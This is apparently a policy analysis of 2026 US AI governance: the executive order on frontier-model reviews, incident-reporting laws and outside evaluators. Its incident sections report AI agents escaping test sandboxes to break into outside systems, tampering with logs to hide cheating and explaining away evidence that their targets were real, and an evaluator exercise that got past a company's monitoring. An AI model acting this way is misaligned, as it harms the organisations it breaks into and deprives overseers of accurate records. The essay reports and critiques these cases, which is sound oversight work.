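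On the other side, reporters named two men who run rival developers, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The reports disagree about when the two spoke to Trump:

| Source | When Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump |
|---|---|
| Axios | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning |
| One person quoted in *Silicon override* | Thursday afternoon, after Trump had postponed the signing |
| Musk | After Trump had declined to sign |
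| Meta, for Zuckerberg | After Trump had dropped the order |

The first version comes from Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported both denials, and Musk added that he still did not know what was in the order. Semafor made the strongest claim, that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Semafor gave no times for any calls.

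*Silicon override* opens by reporting that calls with industry leaders helped persuade Trump not to sign the order, and it names Musk and Zuckerberg among those who warned him. This is hard to reconcile with a later passage, in which one source places their calls on Thursday afternoon, hours after Trump had announced his decision in the Oval Office. The same source said that after these calls Trump told his staff the order could not move forward. If this source is right, the two men's calls could not have caused the postponement, though they may have turned it into something closer to a cancellation.

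### From the draft to the signed order

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross worked to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped them by telling the administration that models were growing more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, and aides finished the wording the next morning.

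The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), matches the May draft almost word for word:

| Provision | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the government's own systems | Deadlines of 30 to 60 days | Same |
| A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury leads, companies join voluntarily | Same |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified benchmark, NSA director decides | Same |
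| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Commerce Department's part in designing the procedure | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Licensing | The section authorises no mandatory licensing | Same |
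| Crimes committed with AI | Attorney General gives them priority | Same |

The other differences are minor wording changes, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government", and a corrected paragraph number. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR, picked out the same two changes. BGR's managing director, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, since Trump had signed practically the same document.

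Sacks praised the signed order. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by pointing out that the order expressly forbids new licensing. But the May draft had contained an identical clause, which had not reassured him then. Of the objections he reportedly put to Trump, the final text addressed only the one about delay.

The clause is also narrower than Sacks made it sound. It prevents officials from citing this section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic's new models ten days after Trump signed the order.

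### How much did the companies change?

The cancellation fails the first condition of the test of influence set out earlier, because no public document records what Sacks asked for. But several outlets, citing officials in a position to know, gave matching accounts of his arguments, which resemble the reasons Trump gave in public. The timing is also consistent with influence, since Sacks called before Trump's announcement. The policy then changed fully to what Sacks wanted and stayed that way for twelve days.

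A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". He probably does, but he presumably felt the same way on Wednesday, when the White House was sending out invitations, and on June 2, so his dislike cannot explain two reversals in two weeks. It may explain why one phone call was enough. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who could not attend at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send someone more junior. That could be a reason to move the ceremony, but it doesn't explain Trump's complaints about the text.

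Competition with China is harder to separate from Sacks's influence, because Sacks used it as an argument. Trump might have reached the same view on his own. But some officials drew the opposite conclusion, warning that without reviews, China could use the new models to attack the United States. Trump settled on Sacks's view just after they spoke, which is decent evidence that the call mattered.

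Sacks very probably caused the delay, but it is much less clear that any frontier developer did. Sacks was passing on concerns from parts of the industry, and one of Cai and colleagues' sources said that other industry leaders, whom the source did not name, also objected. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the models that most worried officials, wanted the order signed. The case that a developer influenced the cancellation therefore depends largely on Musk and Zuckerberg, and on whether Axios or the two companies' bosses have the times of the calls right, which a record of the calls would settle. Both sides have a motive for their accounts, since Musk and Meta would prefer not to look responsible, and officials who had just lost an argument may have wanted to blame billionaires.

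The case for influence is stronger on the review window. Before the planned signing, industry officials asked for a 14-day window, three people told Cai and colleagues, and Sacks also wanted a shorter period. The final order cut the window from 90 days to 30, which is 60 of the 76 days industry officials had asked to remove. According to WIRED's sources, Trump approved the order because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window, which links the request to the result. The request is known only through anonymous sources, and no report shows which companies made it. But no rival explanation accounts for the 30-day figure as well; a president who simply disliked regulation, for example, could have dropped the window altogether.

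A claim of regulatory capture would also need to show that cutting the review period harmed the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a review too short to find the risks as one possible gap in the scheme. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the original order but acknowledged that a 90-day review puts participating companies at a real disadvantage in a fast race, because they release their models later than companies that don't take part. They also doubted that CAISI could keep up, citing the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. With overlapping 90-day reviews, a small staff might have several models waiting at once. A shorter window reduces the delay for companies but gives testers a third of the time to find the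 same problems.

Comparing the texts also misses any influence companies had before May. Officials had consulted technology executives at length before the draft leaked. Those meetings may have influenced the voluntary design and the clause on licensing, or both may reflect the administration's own reasons for rejecting Hassett's idea. It is equally unclear whether companies influenced the choice of the NSA to set the threshold, since the intelligence agencies and at least some in the industry both wanted those agencies in charge. The Commerce Department, which had been fighting to keep its role, is the most likely source of the new mention of the Commerce Secretary.

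Bannon's group got nothing it had asked for, although its view was popular with Republican voters. The day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing of models before release. Kahn reported that 87% also wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, a power the order does not include. A poll released by a campaign group is not conclusive evidence of public opinion.

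### The voluntary framework

The order left the details to the agencies, which completed the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 officials showed it to selected companies but did not publish it, so people sought it under freedom-of-information law. That law exempts classified material and trade secrets, so even a successful request may disclose the procedure but not the benchmark.

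There are good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. A published list of test tasks would show attackers which techniques the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Companies would also be reluctant to hand over unreleased models if rivals could learn about them, so the order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against insiders. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber threat information would attract hackers.

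These reasons apply to the benchmark and to what companies submit, but much less to the procedure. Attackers would gain little from knowing which office a developer should contact, how long officials take to answer, what happens if they disagree with the developer about a model, or how they choose trusted partners.

Keeping those rules private favours the companies that have seen them. A developer that officials briefed on August 4 could plan a release around the review and object to anything unworkable, while a smaller competitor would have to guess what the rules were. The choice of partners matters even more, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a classified benchmark, combined with a say over partners, gives officials a way to favour some companies over others. They thought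 the security benefits were worth that risk, but they made that judgement before the White House decided to withhold the framework. It is harder to defend when outsiders cannot check how officials use the power.

Even an unpublished framework may improve on what came before. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, called the alternative "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials getting access through back channels on terms they set case by case. The restrictions on Mythos in the spring fit that description. Under the framework, a company at least has a fixed procedure to follow and a 30-day limit, although the order creates no right enforceable in court.

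OpenAI submitted its Astra model through the framework, which shows that a leading developer will use it. But OpenAI had supported the order since May and had worked with CAISI's predecessor since 2024, so it was already one of the developers most likely to take part. A submission from xAI or Meta would be more informative. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay away, and that those that join may face probing questions about their training data and their own safety test results.

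Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. After June 12, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could restrict a released model within days, and showing the government a model before release might seem an easy way to reduce that risk. Sacks had warned that voluntary reviews would become compulsory in practice. If they do, the pressure will have come from a power the government held before Trump signed the order.

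## Telling governments about incidents and dangerous findings

The voluntary framework covers models that a company is preparing to release. Several of the events that most alarmed governments in 2026 happened outside it, during companies' own tests, when models broke into other organisations' computers. Officials mostly depended on others to tell them about these incidents. California's incident-reporting law, the only one of its kind then in force in the United States, did not apply.

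### Where a report can go

When a developer voluntarily notifies an agency, no rule sets the form, deadline or recipient, so the company decides what to send and to whom. In September 2026, OpenAI told Australia that one of its AI agents had got into a government health data site. OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox, and the responsible minister heard about it five days later, as Whiteman, Gold and Saltman reported in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*.

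Companies can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Governments are not parties to the agreement, so officials learn what the companies share only if someone tells them. Outsiders cannot see how much the members share. In one slightly discouraging case, Anthropic began checking its own tests for break-ins in July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI's public announcement and does not mention the Forum.

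The June 2 executive order added a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury leads and companies may join. When a model finds a flaw in someone else's product, the maker needs to know most urgently, and the usual practice is to tell it privately so that it can write a fix before attackers find out. OpenAI did this on July 6, when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's models had found, a day after an alert led staff to investigate. A clearinghouse could help when a flaw affects many products, but a report that a model had misbehaved would not obviously belong there.

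### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
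- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives companies much less time to report incidents. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that companies have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened, or learn facts that would make it reasonable to think so. In Europe, the AI Act sets the basic reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

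| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident above | Critical safety incidents, with a definition close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
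| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
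| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | A yearly summary | No routine publication |

Both American laws apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, whatever its revenue. In its report, a company gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in a short, plain statement and notes whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model.

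The law was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had reported an injury or damage close to a billion dollars, so only the clause on deception could still have applied.

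KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or logs to hide cheating. A regulator could have argued that these attempts met the deception clause, although it would still have needed to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's quoted remark does not explain which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

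New York's 72-hour deadline would make no difference to a case like this one if the state's officials interpret their similar definition the way California's did. The European rules seem to fit better, because the Code gives signatories five days to report a model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach. But a lawyer could object that the AI Act regulates models that companies offer in the EU, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

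### When companies noticed, and whom they told

The dates below come mainly from the two companies' own accounts. Dates for the Australian case also come from Whiteman and colleagues and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Case (2026) | Happened | Developer noticed | Victim told | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 | Unclear | September 9 |
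| Anthropic: three other models, three organisations | From April | July 23–24 | July 27 (two of the three reached) | Not mentioned | July 30 |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | September 10; minister told five days later | Late September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20, after earlier warnings | July 20 | Date unclear | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |

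In July, both companies notified the affected organisations quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after it identified all three incidents. Most of the delay came before the companies noticed the incidents. Anthropic took roughly three months to find the earliest of its three July cases and at least six to find the one from January. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened either delay.

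Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. It published a notice on July 16 and reported the attack to law enforcement, so the authorities knew about it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gave no date.

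OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation that was behaving oddly, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They shut that part down, fixed what they had found and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A report to a government within 72 hours of the July 5 discovery would have arrived by July 8, three days before the breach of Hugging Face began. No law required one, since the damage was still inside OpenAI. It is far from certain that an agency would have reacted in three days, but writing the report might have made senior people look harder at what their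 staff had found.

In the Australian case, 84 days passed between the breach and the notice. OpenAI says it learned in August that its agent had entered the government's system, so it waited at least ten days, and possibly as many as 40, to tell the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long" and called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and Defence Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor. But the government had no other way of finding out, because its systems had not detected the agent. Albanese also wanted investigators to examine that failure, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked government medical website*.

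The table is certainly incomplete. Mission Local reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and that a Reuters investigation made this public more than three months later. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a case at Meta, and in September The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported one at Google. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates UK AISI's disclosure of its own testing incident to August 4. On the day Albanese spoke, the research lab Transluce said it had found agents trying unsuccessfully to get into outside systems since at least March. A company that found such an incident and kept quiet would not appear in any of these accounts.

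### The lattice cryptography results

Anthropic had more control over the timing when it disclosed a finding in cryptography. On the night of November 30, 2026, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM, which sets up shared encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. No attacker was using the method, so no victim needed an urgent warning, and the company could have experts check the work before anyone else saw it.

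Researchers in the field learned of the attack after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). That gave some of them up to two weeks' notice. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government, but has not publicly said when or to which agencies. Several of the cryptographers who saw the findings early belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers that assessed whether the attack threatened the standards as used in practice.

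The panel concluded that it did not. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that, at the key sizes in the two standards, the new method needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) relays the panel's estimate that the number of quantum operations needed for an attack would be at least 302 digits long. The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the method, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.

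NIST, which sets the standards, responded on December 3, three days after the papers were published and almost a week after the rumours began. In its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), it said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. If NIST was among the agencies that received a draft, it might have been able to publish that assessment alongside the papers.

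The rumours began on Friday, November 27, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday an Anthropic engineer linked to the panel's new website, and people online took this to mean that something was wrong with encryption. By Monday, two House Democrats were asking for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks" like him to say that cryptocurrencies were safe. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes him and other critics who were much ruder.

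Kobeissi had a point, since Anthropic could hardly expect the finding to stay secret after telling a whole research community, and a short early statement that no deployed system was at risk would have revealed little. But a developer can make that statement only when the finding is harmless in practice. If the attack had worked against real systems, a leak from the same reviewers could have started a race between attackers and the people replacing the encryption. A developer with a dangerous result would need to tell fewer people and tell the agencies first.

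### Speed, accuracy and legal risk

Anthropic's July disclosure shows how a fast report can mislead. The company wrote that its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning roughly that the fault lay in how the tests were set up, not in how the models were inclined to behave. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they had apparently believed that the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic took much of this back, saying it now thought the models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the first analysis. The quick search behind the July report had also missed the January incident, which Anthropic found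 only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

For about six weeks, an official who relied on the July account had reason to think that better-configured test networks would solve the problem. Someone drafting rules in August would have started from the wrong diagnosis. The developer's explanation is the part of an incident report most likely to influence policy, and it takes the longest to get right.

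Waiting until September would still have been worse. The affected organisations needed to know that someone had been inside their systems, and Anthropic got that right in July. Hugging Face handled its first notice well, reporting what it knew and saying that it was still assessing the effects on customers. Dubach traces the later corrections, made on July 27 and July 30, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Reporting rules can allow for such corrections. SB 53 lets a developer amend its first report, and the European Code calls for an initial report, followed by updates and a final report.

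Lawyers have better reasons to advise delay. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did, it would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It is much less clear how far a company is liable for a break-in that no employee intended. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the company, and members of Congress demanded records. A rival that kept quiet about a similar incident would have faced neither. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer to wait for the full investigation.

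OpenAI's disclosure was also less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had already published its notice and gone to the police, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might well have identified the company themselves. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies will volunteer bad news, since the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. But Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public. A confidential report to the California government would not have led it to search 141,006 test runs. This is a strong argument for publishing at least an outline of an incident as well as reporting it to a regulator.

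The legal scholars Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring would address the delays before anyone noticed an incident, which are the longest in the table. In the quoted passage, OpenAI does not specify whether a company would then have to tell the state what it found.

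## Working with academics and independent researchers

Officials who cannot check a developer's claims themselves often turn to outside researchers. In September 2026, the president of the nonprofit evaluator METR gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Updates* lists the testimony alongside reviews of companies' risk reports and comments to federal agencies going back to 2023.

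Academics and independent researchers are most useful to officials when they disagree with the AI developer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report dealt partly with the danger that AI would speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered little evidence of the level of risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. An official who had only Anthropic's report would have struggled to spot these weaknesses.

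### Who chooses the researcher, who pays and who can block publication

Most academics have access only to the models that developers sell to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic give free credits for those models to researchers whose applications they approve, and OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 per applicant. That is enough to pay for a modest study of how a model answers questions, but the credits do not give researchers access to training data or unreleased models.

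Researchers who test safeguards also run a legal risk, because they have to do what a criminal would do, such as asking a model for help with a weapon. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Without that promise, the company decides afterwards whether someone was doing research or abusing the product.

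Grants can pay for larger projects. The Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. A few evaluators work with a company's internal data, and governments commission academics to write official assessments.

| Form of access | Who chooses the researcher | Who pays | Who can block publication |
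|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for public models | The company | The company, in credits | Nobody, but the company can close an account |
| Testing under a safe harbour | Researchers choose themselves | Their own funders | Nobody, provided they report flaws responsibly |
| AI Safety Fund grants | The fund's managers, with expert advisers | Companies and philanthropic donors | The launch announcement gave nobody a veto |
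| Evaluation with internal data | The company | Varies; METR takes no pay | The company can usually redact, and sometimes has to give permission |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain appointed the chair; governments nominate the advisers | Governments, chiefly Britain's | Nobody outside the expert group |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data it received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and counts of code written. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither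 requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR published its conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and they subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

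The main published evidence is an index Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with a much smaller speed-up, and the case for a doubling depends heavily on evidence that METR could not publish.

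METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and for the public version it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers only that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He called the details commercially sensitive and said publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

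Both are plausible reasons not to publish, but neither would prevent a government agency or a congressional committee from reading the full version in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The redactions also make it hard to settle disagreements. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord puts the speed-up at about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord cannot check the redacted parts.

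Earlier reviews lost less to redaction. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage to be justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. How a company speeds up its research is a more valuable commercial secret than whether its models might sabotage something, so companies may be least open about the subject on which officials have the least information.

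### How METR's view differed from Anthropic's

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor its internal development more closely before it reaches the threshold.

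Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

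In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's phrase "less than a factor of 2" accurately described 1.97 but left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and an official deciding whether the extra precautions were due would probably agree.

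Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its planned share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. In the week METR published, Anthropic had already written in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had presumably read METR's draft by then, so METR may have hastened the admission, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its position because of METR or because of its own data.

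### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies used to give outside evaluators access to models more often than to internal records. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that testers had received both early checkpoints and final candidates of o3. In 2026, evaluators also began to examine the companies' own defences. In March, a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October METR published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which gives companies a practical reason to invite outside evaluators.

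In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord pledging to use independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

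These terms are much better than those for the acceleration assessment, which Anthropic treats as a separate project. Much of what Anthropic redacted in November probably concerned training methods, which don't obviously belong in any of those categories. The next time METR wants to publish something of that kind, it will become clear whether Anthropic keeps the categories narrow.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators one tier down receive less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them.

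Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run.

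In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, can talk only to certain staff, and will not check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but their firing also gives their former colleagues a new reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

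In September, before Apollo Research signed with OpenAI, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The published terms deal mostly with access, so it is still unclear whether a bad finding would delay a model.

### The International AI Safety Report

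Governments can also commission researchers directly. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to a shorter update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), the panel gives technical feedback only. The experts, who make no policy recommendations, had full discretion over the content, so no government or company could remove a finding.

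Company staff, like civil society groups, can comment on drafts but don't decide what goes in them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft supplied reviewers for the first edition, in January 2025. Companies probably have more influence through the evidence they release, because the writers summarise published research and cannot weigh data that a developer keeps to itself. The February edition appeared nine months before METR's findings about Anthropic, so it could not cite them. Even an edition written today could cite METR's conclusion but not most of the evidence behind it.

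The pool of writers is also small. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, for example, worked on both this report and California's expert report on frontier AI. Governments that rely on the same few people will get consistent advice, but any mistakes in it will affect them all.

### Does dependence on companies bend the research?

Critics argue that researchers who rely on a company's money, computing power or data will gradually come to study what suits the company. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, since an academic who hopes for another year of computing credits may drop an awkward question, and the company can choose which proposals to support.

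Technology companies fund many academics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. This shows how many researchers have a possible conflict of interest, but not whether it changed their findings. The evidence is stronger in medicine, where reviewers can compare company-funded drug trials with independent ones and have found that the company-funded trials reach favourable conclusions more often. Nobody can make that comparison for research on AI developers' internal data, because all of it requires the developers' permission.

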